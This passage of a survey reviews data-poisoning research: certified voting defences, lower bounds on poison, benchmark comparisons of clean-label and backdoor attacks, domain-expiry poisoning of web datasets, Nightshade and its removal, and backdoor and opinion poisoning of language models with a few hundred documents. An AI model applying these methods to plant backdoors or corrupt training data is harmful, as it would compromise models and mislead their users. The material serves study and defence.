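*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) avoided this problem by making no assumption about what poison does to a model. Its method, DPA, splits the training set into $k$ parts, trains a separate network on each, and classifies each test image by a vote of the networks. One poisoned point can affect only one network, so the proof assumes that the attacker fully controls that network's vote.

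Suppose 100 networks vote on an image, 60 for "ship", 30 for "frog" and 10 for other classes. At worst, a poisoned point moves one vote from ship to frog, which shrinks the gap of 30 by two. After 14 poisoned points, ship still wins by 46 to 44. A fifteenth ties the two classes at 45, and DPA settles ties in favour of the class with the lower number. The certificate is 15 if ship has the lower number and 14 if frog does.

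The proof requires each point to be assigned to a part based on that point alone. Levine and Feizi add up an image's pixel values, divide by $k$ and use the remainder to choose the part, so adding poison never moves a clean image to another part. They also sort each part and fix the random seeds, so that the same data always produce the same network. An altered image may land in a different part, so each alteration counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, and seven alterations are equivalent to fourteen additions.

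*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee extends to backdoors, provided the trigger doesn't already fool networks trained on clean data.

The table shows the number of added or removed points at which half of the test images are still both correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Networks | Certified points | Accuracy of the vote without poison | Accuracy of a single network |
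|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 448 | 95.85% | 76.97% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 509 | 93.36% | 49.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 70.16% | 56.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.65% | 35.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | None | 44.52% | 23.20% |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 20 | 89.20% | 73.94% |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 4 | 55.90% | 35.64% |

Using more networks allows larger certificates, up to $k/2$ for $k$ networks, but leaves each network with less training data. This still works well on MNIST. With 3,000 parts, each network trains on about 20 digits and gets half the test images wrong, but the vote is right 93% of the time. CIFAR-10 is too hard for networks trained on so few images.

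Nine points are 0.018% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Geiping and colleagues used 500 poisoned images, so this certificate doesn't rule out their attack. The defender also loses a lot of accuracy, since an ordinary ResNet-18 classifies about 95% of clean test images correctly. However, the certificates cover attackers who can choose new poison for every test image. An indiscriminate attacker has to use one set of poison against all of them, so the true damage should be smaller than the certified limit.

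The guarantee is much stronger if the attacker can change only labels. The images are then all trustworthy, so every network can use features learned from all of them without their labels, and only the labels need to be split among the networks. With 1,000 networks, Levine and Feizi certified half of the CIFAR-10 test images against 392 flipped labels, at 89% accuracy.

### Getting larger certificates

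DPA's proof overestimates the attacker, and later methods have reduced the overestimate. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) introduces a method, Finite Aggregation, in which the defender cuts the data into smaller pieces, gives each piece to $d$ networks and trains $d$ times as many networks in total. A poisoned point then reaches $d$ networks, but some of them may already vote for the runner-up, and the attacker gains nothing by controlling those. If a piece goes to four networks, of which two vote for the winner, one for the runner-up and one for another class, capturing all four shifts the gap between winner and runner-up by five votes, instead of the eight if all four had voted for the winner. Finite Aggregation increased the share of certified images on CIFAR-10 by up to 3.87 percentage points, with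 the same accuracy on clean data.

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses the votes that DPA wastes. In the example, ten networks voted for neither ship nor frog. In a second round, every network votes for whichever of the two it scores higher, and if eight of the ten choose ship, the result is 68 to 32. An attacker would then need at least 18 points to change the second-round result, but could also try to change which classes reach that round, so the certificate is the smaller of the numbers of points needed for the two attacks. Adding the run-off to Finite Aggregation certified up to 4.73 percentage points more of CIFAR-10. Adding it to plain DPA sometimes beat Finite Aggregation with about a thirty-second of the training. When Rezaei and colleagues also used extra compute to improve the individual networks, the gain over Finite Aggregation was as high as 27 percentage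 points in some settings.

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, a 2026 paper, drops the assumption that one poisoned label is enough to change a network's vote. If every network in the example could withstand two flipped labels, an attacker who needs 15 votes would have to flip three labels in each of 15 networks' training sets, or 45 in total. The paper computes this resistance exactly for sufficiently wide networks, and finds that a few robust networks can give stronger guarantees than many fragile ones. It covers only label flips, and the same calculation for networks of ordinary width is still an open problem.

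*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a learner needs $n$ clean examples to get an input right, a training set of $N$ examples can tolerate only about $N/n$ poisoned ones. A task that takes 5,000 images to learn would then tolerate around ten poisoned images in 50,000. If the conjecture is true, the voting defences DPA and Finite Aggregation are within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as they use the learner that needs the least data. Further large gains would have to come from learning with fewer examples.

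Other researchers certify a single model, because voting can require thousands of networks and far more data than one network. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) does this for gradient-based training, but for smaller models than voting can handle. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) gives exact answers for standard training, but it uses a kind of optimisation that usually becomes very slow on large problems.

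Voting has also spread beyond images. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies it to networks of linked items by putting each link or label in exactly one part. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends it to language models that follow instructions or call software tools, and computes how many poisoned examples an attacker would need for a targeted attack. It claims to give the first certified guarantees for generated language.

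### How many points the attacker needs

Researchers have also calculated the least poison that a particular attack requires. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, start with an attacker who has already chosen the model $\theta_p$ that the victim should learn. The victim will learn it only if no other model has a lower total loss. Leaving out the penalty on large parameters, the number of poisoned points must therefore be at least

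$$\frac{\mathcal{L}(D,\theta_p) - \mathcal{L}(D,\theta)}{\max_z \big[\ell(z,\theta) - \ell(z,\theta_p)\big]}$$

for every other model $\theta$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the summed loss. The top is the lead that $\theta$ has on the clean data, and the bottom is the most that one poisoned point can reduce it. If the clean model leads by 100 and a point can recover at most 2, the attacker needs at least 50 points.

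Their attack uses the same comparison. It trains a model on the data so far, adds the point where that model's loss exceeds the target model's by the most, and repeats. For convex losses with suitable regularisation, they prove that the victim's model converges to the target model. For a support vector machine, the table compares the number of poisoning points the attack used with the lower bound on the number needed to produce the same model.

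| Dataset and target | Clean training points | Points used | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, misclassify one low-income group | 15,682 | 1,866 | 1,667 |
| MNIST 1s and 7s, 5% error | 13,007 | 1,737 | 874 |
| MNIST 1s and 7s, 15% error | 13,007 | 6,192 | 4,904 |
| Dogs and fish, 10% error | 1,800 | 32 | 15 |
| Dogs and fish, 30% error | 1,800 | 169 | 83 |

The attack on Adult was close to the best possible for that model. On the other datasets, a better attack might need only half as many points. But each bound applies to only one model, and a different model with the same error might take less poison to produce.

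Making 1s and 7s confusable takes a lot of poison, which is consistent with later tests in which 3% poison did them little damage. Suya and colleagues later linked such resistance to well-separated classes and a narrow range of poison points available to the attacker. They proved that these conditions are enough to ensure resistance in idealised data where each class forms a Gaussian cloud.

### Models that poison can't reach

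The 2022 attack by Lu, Kamath and Yu lowered a convolutional network's accuracy on MNIST by 1.11 points. Editing the network's parameters directly would lower accuracy by 24.78 points while changing the parameters less overall than the attack did. Harmful models therefore exist close to the clean one. Lu, Kamath and Yu asked in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) whether poisoned data could produce such models.

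Training can settle on chosen parameters $w$ only if the poison's gradient cancels the clean data's gradient there. Taking the dot product of both with $w$ gives a necessary condition:

$$\langle w, g_{\text{clean}} \rangle + \varepsilon\,\langle w, g_{\text{poison}} \rangle = 0$$

where the $g$ are average gradients and $\varepsilon$ is the ratio of poisoned to clean points. In two-class logistic regression, a point contributes $-t/(1+e^t)$ to the poison term, where $t$ is positive if $w$ classifies the point correctly. Moving the point further onto the correct side increases $t$, but $w$ then fits the point so well that its gradient fades. The contribution never falls below −0.278, so the attacker needs

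$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{\langle w, g_{\text{clean}} \rangle}{0.278}$$

If the clean term is 0.1, the poison must amount to at least 36% of the clean data, however cleverly the attacker designs it.

Least-squares regression has no such threshold, because a point's effect on the fitted model grows without limit as the model's error on that point grows. In the line-fitting example, the attacker couldn't push the slope below −0.048 because the label was fixed at −1. If the attacker can choose any label, the single point (1, −11) gives a slope of −1, and other labels can give any other slope.

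Lu and colleagues then extended the KKT attack to neural networks, for which the condition is necessary but not sufficient. Their version, *gradient cancelling*, uses as its decoy a harmful model made by editing parameters. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points. A budget of 100% means there are as many poisoned points as clean ones.

| Victim | 2022 attack, 3% | Gradient cancelling, 3% | Gradient cancelling, 100% | Harmful model itself | Estimated threshold |
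|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 2.79 | 22.97 | 67.01 | 70.87 | 115% |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 1.11 | 9.55 | 23.80 | 24.78 | 98% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 5.54 | 13.73 | 18.33 | 21.69 | 129% |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 4.42 | 13.22 | 20.15 | 24.77 | 108% |

The thresholds in the table are estimates from the two-class formula, which Lu and colleagues used because it predicted their results better. The limits they proved are about four times lower for ten classes and about eleven times lower for TinyImageNet. Even these are well above 3%, so an attack with 3% poison cannot reach the harmful model exactly, but it still did more than half of that model's damage to ResNet-18.

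### Why have indiscriminate attacks on deep networks been weak?

This is partly because the attacks were poor. With the same 3% budget, gradient cancelling did more than eight times as much damage to the convolutional network as the 2022 attack. Engstrom and colleagues also made a far more effective attack than earlier ones by computing exact gradients.

Some of the gain came from images with impossible pixel values. When Lu and colleagues limited the values to the normal range, the convolutional network lost 5.87 points instead of 9.55, and when they also filtered the data with Sever, it lost 4.36. The attacker also knew the clean training data and the network's architecture. The improvement is still large, so the weak results before 2023 are not good evidence that deep networks resist this kind of poison.

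With 0.8% poison, gradient cancelling lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by 2.77 points. DPA, using a vote among 1,200 networks, reduced that loss to 1.66 points. But splitting the data had already lowered accuracy on clean data by 3.6 points, so a defender worried only about average accuracy would have done better without DPA.

The attacker's goal is probably the rest of the reason. A model that makes many mistakes fits the clean data badly, so the poisoned points have to offset its extra loss on that data. The total extra loss grows with the training set, so the number of poisoned points has to grow too. A model that misclassifies one image, or only images with a trigger, can fit the clean data almost as well as the clean model does, which leaves the poison very little loss to offset. Suya and colleagues proved their lower bound only for convex models, but the same reasoning would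 explain why gradient matching needed to poison just 0.05% of ImageNet, and why some attacks on language models need a nearly constant number of examples however much clean data there is.

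## How well do the attacks work outside the conditions they were designed for?

Most success rates for targeted and backdoor attacks come from experiments that the attacks' inventors designed. These experiments differ in the victim's network, the training recipe, the pixel limit and the size of the dataset, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean a stronger attack. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) reran the best-known attacks in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* to see how much these choices matter.

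Schwarzschild and colleagues first tested feature collision, convex polytope, the hidden trigger backdoor and the *clean-label backdoor* on CIFAR-10, under conditions close to those of the original papers. The hidden trigger backdoor keeps its trigger out of the training data, while the clean-label backdoor distorts correctly labelled images and then adds a small patch as the trigger. The researchers then changed one condition at a time. The table gives the success rates, mostly over 100 trials with random targets.

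| Conditions | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original paper | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Crops, flips and the SGD optimiser | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% | 88% (no change) | 80% | 18% |
| Pixel limit of 8 | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Features learned from a different dataset | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
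| Network unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% | 86% (no change) | 2% |

The setup in the second row is close to how most people train image classifiers, and no attack succeeded much more than 50% of the time there. (The paper's main text gives 19% instead of 12% for convex polytope.) Schwarzschild and colleagues attribute part of the drop to SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, a standard rule for turning gradients into parameter updates. The original tests of feature collision and convex polytope used Adam instead. But with Adam and the same crops and flips, feature collision succeeded 42% of the time and convex polytope 37%. Changing the optimiser lowered the success rate only for convex polytope, and the crops and flips probably account for most of the remaining drop.

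Some of the attacks also relied on changes that a person could see. Feature collision had no strict pixel limit, and one of its poisoned cat images was unrecognisable. This version worked 92% of the time, but the "clean-label" description did not really fit it. When each pixel value could change by at most 8, the success rate fell to 7%.

An attacker who wants a security camera to miss a particular car can't know exactly which picture the camera will take. Schwarzschild and colleagues simulated this uncertainty by flipping the target image horizontally after the attack. Feature collision then worked 7% of the time and convex polytope 40%. Backdoors depend on the trigger rather than on one exact image. The clean-label backdoor's success fell from 86% to 2% when it used the hidden trigger attack's patch, resized to fit.

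The class pairs in the original papers don't seem to have been easy targets, though. Feature collision succeeded 80% of the time on its original pair, aeroplanes and frogs, compared with 92% on random pairs. For convex polytope the difference was only five percentage points, which could be due to chance.

### The same percentage, different results

Schwarzschild and colleagues also varied the size of the training set while keeping the poison budget at 1%. They otherwise tested each attack under its original conditions.

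| Attack | 5 poisoned images in 500 | 50 in 5,000 | 500 in 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 46% | 63% | 78% |
| Convex polytope | 100% | 88% | 26% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 6% | 10% | 92% |
| Hidden trigger backdoor | 26% | 50% | 53% |

Convex polytope was the best of the four attacks on the smallest dataset and the worst on the largest, and the reverse was true of the clean-label backdoor. Five poisoned images are presumably too few to teach a network a trigger, but 500 are enough. A paper that reports only the percentage of poisoned data can therefore make either attack look stronger, depending on the size of the dataset.

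### A common benchmark

To compare the attacks fairly, Schwarzschild and colleagues gave each one the same targets and the same images to alter, and let it change each pixel value by at most 8. They added bullseye polytope and gradient matching to the comparison but left out MetaPoison. In the fine-tuning tests, the victim trains only the last layer, on data new to the network. On CIFAR-10, the attacker can alter 25 of 2,500 images for fine-tuning and 500 of 50,000 for training from scratch. On TinyImageNet, the attacker can alter 250 images in either case.

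| Attack | CIFAR-10, fine-tuned, known network | CIFAR-10, fine-tuned, unknown network | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, fine-tuned, known network | TinyImageNet, fine-tuned, unknown network | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% | 49% | 2% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 100% | 10.5% | 44% |
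| Gradient matching | Not tested | Not tested | 26% | Not tested | Not tested | 32% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5% | 6.5% | 1% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| Hidden trigger backdoor | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% | 3% | 0.5% | 0% |

No attack ranks first in every column. Bullseye polytope is by far the strongest when the attacker knows the network, but it is almost useless against CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch, where only gradient matching works. On TinyImageNet, it beat gradient matching even against networks trained from scratch, but each figure comes from only 25 trials, so the gap could be noise. The order of feature collision and convex polytope reverses between the two datasets. The paper's appendix gives lower fine-tuning success rates on CIFAR-10 for four of the attacks, for example 24% instead of 33% for convex polytope, but the top three stay in the same order.

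The success rates for unknown networks, already low, overstate the effect of poisoning. The two unknown CIFAR-10 networks had about 77% accuracy after fine-tuning on clean data. If their mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, the attacker would get the desired label about 2.5% of the time without poisoning anything.

The benchmark limits the attacker strictly, however. Geiping and colleagues reached 90% success with gradient matching on CIFAR-10 when the pixel limit was 16. The benchmark is good evidence that published success rates don't carry over to other conditions, but an attacker who can make larger changes could do much better than the results in the table.

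### Why poison fails on an unfamiliar network

In the benchmark's from-scratch test on CIFAR-10, the attacker computed the poison on a ResNet-18. Gradient matching succeeded 45% of the time against other ResNet-18s, 25% against MobileNetV2 and 8% against VGG11, using the same poisoned images for all three.

A faint change to an image works by adding up thousands of tiny effects, and those effects depend on the network. Suppose one of the surrogate's features is a sum of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, each multiplied by either 1 or −1. An attacker who can move each value by 8 raises the values multiplied by 1 and lowers those multiplied by −1, which shifts the feature by 8 × 3,072 = 24,576. If the victim's corresponding feature has the same sign at only 60% of the positions, the changes at the other 40% push it the wrong way, and the total shift is a fifth as large. If the signs are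 unrelated, the effects mostly cancel and the typical shift is about 443.

The usual remedy is to use an *ensemble* of several surrogates. MetaPoison, for example, uses 24. In the example above, suppose any two networks agree on 60% of the signs because each partly follows a common pattern. An attacker with three surrogates could use the majority sign at each position. In a simple model, the signs of the change then match those of an unseen network at 64% of positions, which raises the shift on that network from 20% of the maximum to 28%. But they match each surrogate at only 80% of positions, so the shift on each surrogate falls from 100% to 60%.

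The experiments show the same trade-off. The table uses the CIFAR-10 fine-tuning benchmark with larger budgets.

| Attack | Poisoned images in 2,500 | One surrogate: known network | One surrogate: unknown network | Ensemble: known network | Ensemble: unknown network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 50 | 23% | 7% | 17% | 19.5% |
| Feature collision | 250 | 93% | 17% | 79% | 69% |
| Convex polytope | 50 | 24% | 8% | 22% | 22% |
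| Convex polytope | 250 | 49% | 5% | 47% | 37% |

A fivefold increase in poison hardly helped against unknown networks when the attack used one surrogate, but with an ensemble the same increase raised the success rate of feature collision from 19.5% to 69%. However, 250 images are a tenth of the training set, and Schwarzschild and colleagues consider even a tenth of one class a large budget in practice. They also don't list the networks in the ensemble. If it included the victims' architectures, the gain is weaker evidence that the attack works against unknown networks.

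With 250 poisoned images, feature collision also beat convex polytope, although Zhu and colleagues had designed convex polytope for unfamiliar networks. Their original comparison was uneven because it put a pixel limit on convex polytope but not on feature collision.

Schwarzschild and colleagues give no computing times for the ensembles. Each update to the poison has to pass through every surrogate, so computing time should grow roughly in proportion to the number of surrogates. The attacker also has to train or download each one.

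### What it costs to control a small share of the data

All these tests assume that the poison gets into the training set. To check how plausible this is, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for the ten CIFAR-10 class names and recorded where the first 100 results for each came from. Depending on the class, the largest source supplied between 5 and 14 of the 100. In a dataset with 1,000 classes of equal size, an attacker who controlled 10% of one class would control only 0.01% of the whole dataset.

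Many web-scale image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the domains later expire, and whoever buys them can change the images that later users download. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated that $60 would have been enough to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets of captioned images. In LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images.

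In this case, the attacker can change the images but not their captions. To test whether that is enough, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model mislabelled a chosen image 60% of the time. They poisoned no public data, and they found no signs that anyone else had poisoned the two datasets they checked.

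The researchers told the maintainers of ten datasets about the problem and recommended publishing a *cryptographic hash* of each image, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. Six of the datasets now do this, and the most popular download tool can check the hashes. Three datasets came out without hashes after the paper's first version.

The check can also discard much of a dataset. Carlini and colleagues tried it on a dataset of 3.3 million images from 2018. About 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, mostly, it seems, because websites had resized or re-encoded the rest. A strict check would discard 62% of the surviving images, even though the dataset may contain no poison. A looser check that tolerates small changes would keep more of them, but an attacker could design poisoned images to pass it.

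### Nightshade

The best-known public use of optimised poison is Nightshade, a University of Chicago tool that artists can apply to their pictures before posting them, to protect their work. It is designed to damage text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written descriptions, if their makers train on those pictures without permission. The university first released the standalone app on 18 January 2024, according to its *Download Nightshade* page.

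Nightshade is close to feature collision. A text-to-image model usually contains an encoder $E$ that turns each picture into a compressed list of features. To poison the word "dog", the tool takes a picture $x$ of a dog and a picture $a$ of something else, such as a cat, and looks for a change $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_\delta \; \lVert E(x+\delta) - E(a) \rVert^2$$

while keeping the change hard to see. The picture still shows a dog and its caption still mentions a dog, but its features are those of a cat. A model that trains on enough of these pictures starts to produce cats when a user asks for dogs.

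Poisoning one prompt in a text-to-image model takes far fewer images than the size of the training set suggests. A model may learn from hundreds of millions of pictures, but only a small fraction have any particular word in their captions, and the poison competes only with those. Nightshade reports that fewer than 100 poisoned images could corrupt one prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used model. The damage spread to related words, and many separate attacks together could spoil the model's output in general. The poison also transferred well between models, better than the classifier benchmark would suggest, perhaps because text-to-image models often have similar encoders.

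Artists can ask companies not to collect their pictures, but they can't check whether the companies comply. In The Markup's *Meet Nightshade a tool empowering artists to fight back against AI* (2023), Shawn Shan, one of Nightshade's creators, argues that companies will have a reason to work with artists if they can't easily separate the bad data from the good. Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* traces part of the idea for Nightshade to the artist Karla Ortiz, who told the Chicago researchers that she would love a tool that made models produce bananas when someone used her name in a prompt.

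Shan acknowledges that Nightshade does nothing about pictures that companies have already collected. It also doesn't stop anyone from imitating an artist's style. Glaze, a separate tool from the same group, is meant to prevent that, and the University of Chicago advised artists at risk of imitation not to post pictures treated only with Nightshade.

### Finding and removing the changes

Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) found in *LightShed* that poisoned pictures are easy to separate from clean ones, whereas Shan's argument depends on this being hard. Nightshade is public, so anyone can run it on their own pictures to make as many pairs of clean and poisoned images as they like. Foerster and colleagues used such examples to train a detector, which caught 99.98% of Nightshade images and flagged no clean ones.

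*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how LightShed detects and removes the changes that protection tools add to pictures. An autoencoder learns to ignore a picture's content and reconstruct only the added change. If the reconstruction contains enough information to suggest a real change, LightShed flags the picture and subtracts the reconstruction from it. This works because the changes have a more regular structure than the pictures they are hidden in.

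If these rates hold outside the laboratory, Nightshade would lose most of its effect on a company that uses the filter. Only one poisoned picture in 5,000 would get through, so artists would need to post about 500,000 poisoned pictures of dogs for 100 to reach the model. LightShed is also meant to repair the pictures it flags, so the company might still be able to train on them.

Koh and colleagues had the advantage of studying data filters before designing their poison. Artists who post poisoned pictures lose that advantage, because a company can study the poison before building its filter. The University of Chicago's *Glaze and Nightshade* site offers a version of Glaze changed to resist a new attack, but an update can't protect copies of pictures that companies have already downloaded.

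LightShed has to learn from examples. Foerster's university, Cambridge, describes it as detecting known poisoning techniques, so a new technique might evade it for a while. Foerster and colleagues report that one detector can recognise several techniques, which would make evading it harder.

More recently, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) removed protection without using any examples. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, they gave protected pictures to ordinary image-editing models with a short instruction to remove noise. This method resembles the purification that defenders use on poisoned training sets, and it removed the protection in eight tests of six schemes. It also beat LightShed at cleaning pictures protected by Mist, a tool against style imitation. The tests covered style imitation, deepfakes, watermarks and tracing the use of images, so they are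 only indirect evidence about Nightshade.

Pleimling and colleagues also tried to make protections that would survive the editing model by taking it into account when computing the change, but the model still removed them. They suggest hiding the change in an image's broad, slowly varying patterns instead of its fine detail. The VINE watermark already does something similar, but cropping 0.7% of the picture destroyed it.

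Critics worry that artists will rely on protection they don't have. The LightShed project page puts combined downloads of Glaze and Nightshade at over 8.8 million, but TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) says the tools offer "only a false sense of protection". That seems fair for a company willing to run a filter, but one that trains on whatever it downloads is still exposed. The LightShed project's stated aim is to help build stronger tools, which could be tested with *COPYRIGHTMETER* (2024), a common benchmark that covers 17 ways of protecting copyright in text-to-image models and 16 attacks on them.

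## Does optimisation help an attacker who poisons language models?

Nearly all the optimised attacks so far alter images, and text lacks much of what makes them work. If a gradient shows that a slightly brighter pixel would help, the attacker can brighten it slightly. Text consists of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list of perhaps 50,000. The attacker can't change the token "cat" slightly and has to replace it with a different one. A formula that is accurate for small changes may predict the effect of that replacement poorly.

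Language models also take far more computation to train than image networks. MetaPoison trained 24 image networks at once, which isn't feasible with a model that takes thousands of processors weeks to train. Researchers therefore test optimised text poison on very small models, or on larger ones that they only fine-tune.

The attacker also has a better alternative to optimisation, which is to write examples of the behaviour they want. A check of the labels would catch a mislabelled image, but training examples for a language model often pair a request with a reply, and many different replies are acceptable. A checker may therefore miss the attacker's examples unless they read closely.

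### Plain poison already works

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models trained on much more clean text, but planting the backdoor took almost the same number of poisoned documents. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish when the trigger appeared, and they otherwise worked normally.

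Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so it rarely teaches the model a different response to it. This probably explains why extra clean text did so little to dilute the poison. An attacker may need more than 250 poisoned documents to teach a behaviour that ordinary text contradicts, such as an unusual opinion of a well-known company. But for a simple backdoor, computing better poison could save an attacker at most 250 documents, which take little effort to write.

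Plain poison also works in fine-tuning. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) added ten poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones and fine-tuned 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. The poison taught a model to mention something the attacker chose, such as a particular country, whenever it did one kind of task, such as writing a poem. The task itself was the only trigger. A language model wrote the poisoned replies, a second one rated how natural they were, and the attacker kept the best of up to three attempts. The attacker needed no gradients and no access to the victim model.

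In the main test, the attack's success rate averaged 38.8% across 16 versions. With the best version for each model, it exceeded 70% on 11 of the 12 models. The chosen word appeared in about 0.5% of replies on other tasks, and scores on standard tests of ability hardly changed.

Sun and colleagues found that the design of the poison mattered more than the size of the model. Mentioning the chosen word five times in each poisoned reply, rather than once, roughly doubled the success rate. Longer replies were harder to poison, with success falling from 34% at 100 words to 12% at 1,000. An attacker can make choices like these by trying a few versions, so better design may remove some of the apparent need for optimisation. A simple defence, training on the requests as well as the replies, reduced the success rate substantially.

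### How much planted text survives filtering?

In *pretraining*, the first stage in which a language model learns from a huge collection of text, poison can work only if it reaches the training set. Developers usually start with a crawl of the web and discard most of it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much text planted on other people's web pages would remain. They inserted passages of about 38 words into stored copies of web pages, rather than live websites, and applied the filters used to build Dolma 3, an open training corpus.

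| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page could carry planted text | 3.4% |
| The planted text survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% |
| The page passes language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes a quality filter | 47.1% |
| All stages together | 0.13% |

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the corpus. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automation. The estimate is based on one open set of filters, and the companies that train the largest models may use stricter ones.

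The filters removed most of the planted text because they remove most web pages. Ordinary text in the same places passed the last three filters 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for planted text, and Graf and colleagues found no significant effect from swapping one for the other. This leaves optimisation little to improve. When the researchers had a language model revise the planted passages over several rounds, using the filters' results as feedback, survival didn't increase significantly. The filters judge whole pages, so the wording of one short passage probably matters little.

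The wording matters more if the developer has a language model paraphrase web text before training, which some now do to improve its quality. Graf and colleagues tested this on poisoned pages that had already passed the filters. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents. When the poison paired a trigger with harmful replies, the harmful content survived in 70% of documents but the trigger in only 6.7%. Passages that paired a trigger with garbled text, the kind of backdoor that needs so few documents, survived least often, in only 1.2%.

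Graf and colleagues tested whether surviving text would change a model by training models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included handwritten comparisons favouring one of two companies. They then measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a statement favouring that company than to the same statement with the names swapped. The table shows the results for the largest model.

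| Share of training text that is poison | After pretraining | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

Cutting the poison a hundredfold still left more than half of its effect after pretraining. But *instruction tuning*, later training on clean requests and replies, removed most of the effect at every dose. At the largest dose, about 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model and about 14% in the largest. For the largest model, trained on roughly 52 billion tokens, even the smallest dose of 0.001% was about half a million tokens, or some 10,000 passages of this length. So 250 documents are evidently not always enough to change the views expressed in a model's replies. For this kind of poison, the attacker's main problem is making the effect last through later training, and optimisation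 would be valuable if it could do that.

### Editing existing examples

Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *Infusion*, suggest that an attacker might eventually compute poison that lasts through later training, but don't attempt it. Their method computes small edits to existing training examples, so none of the edited examples has to show the behaviour the attacker wants. It extends Koh and Liang's attack on the dog and fish classifier, replacing the exact inverse Hessian with EK-FAC to handle larger models.

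The goal can be any behaviour the attacker can measure, such as the probability of a chosen label on one image. Here the attacker edits the 100 training examples that look most useful and retrains only after finishing all the edits, whereas Koh and Liang retrained after every small change.

Rosser and colleagues first tried this on CIFAR-10, editing 100 of 45,000 training images. They ran 2,000 attacks, using each of the ten labels in turn as the attacker's choice for each of 200 images. The probability of the chosen label rose in every attack, and the share of attacks in which the model predicted that label rose from 10% to 37%. The share started at 10% because the model already predicted one of the ten labels for each image. If those 200 predictions stayed the same, the attack changed the prediction to the chosen label in about 30% of the other 1,800 cases.

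They describe the edits as imperceptible, but this depends on the pixel scale. The formal limit on the change was 1.0, which would be no limit if pixel values run from 0 to 1. However, the attack took 50 steps of 0.001, so it could move a value by at most 0.05 if each step changes a value by at most 0.001. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is about 13 out of 255, between the limits of 8 and 16 that Geiping and colleagues used. A change of that size is faint, but a careful observer might see it.

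Infusion did much better than random noise of the same size or a single mislabelled copy of the target image. When the attacker replaced all 100 images with mislabelled copies of the target, Infusion matched the result only in some experiments, though it has the advantage of leaving the labels unchanged.

The training schedule also favoured the attack. The victim model trained on clean data for nine epochs and on the edited data only for the tenth and last, so it was still close to the model the attacker had used for the calculation. The effect shrank with longer retraining. Transfer to a different type of network was weak and inconsistent, even though the reported results are the best for each pair of classes.

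Rosser and colleagues then tested the method on text. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to encrypt words by shifting each letter a given number of places in the alphabet. They tried to make it use the wrong shift by editing the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, which an attacker who controls only text can't do. The edits still rarely changed the model's answer when it was confident in the correct one. They worked best where the model already gave the wrong shift some probability, so Rosser and colleagues concluded that the method mainly amplifies what a model has already learned.

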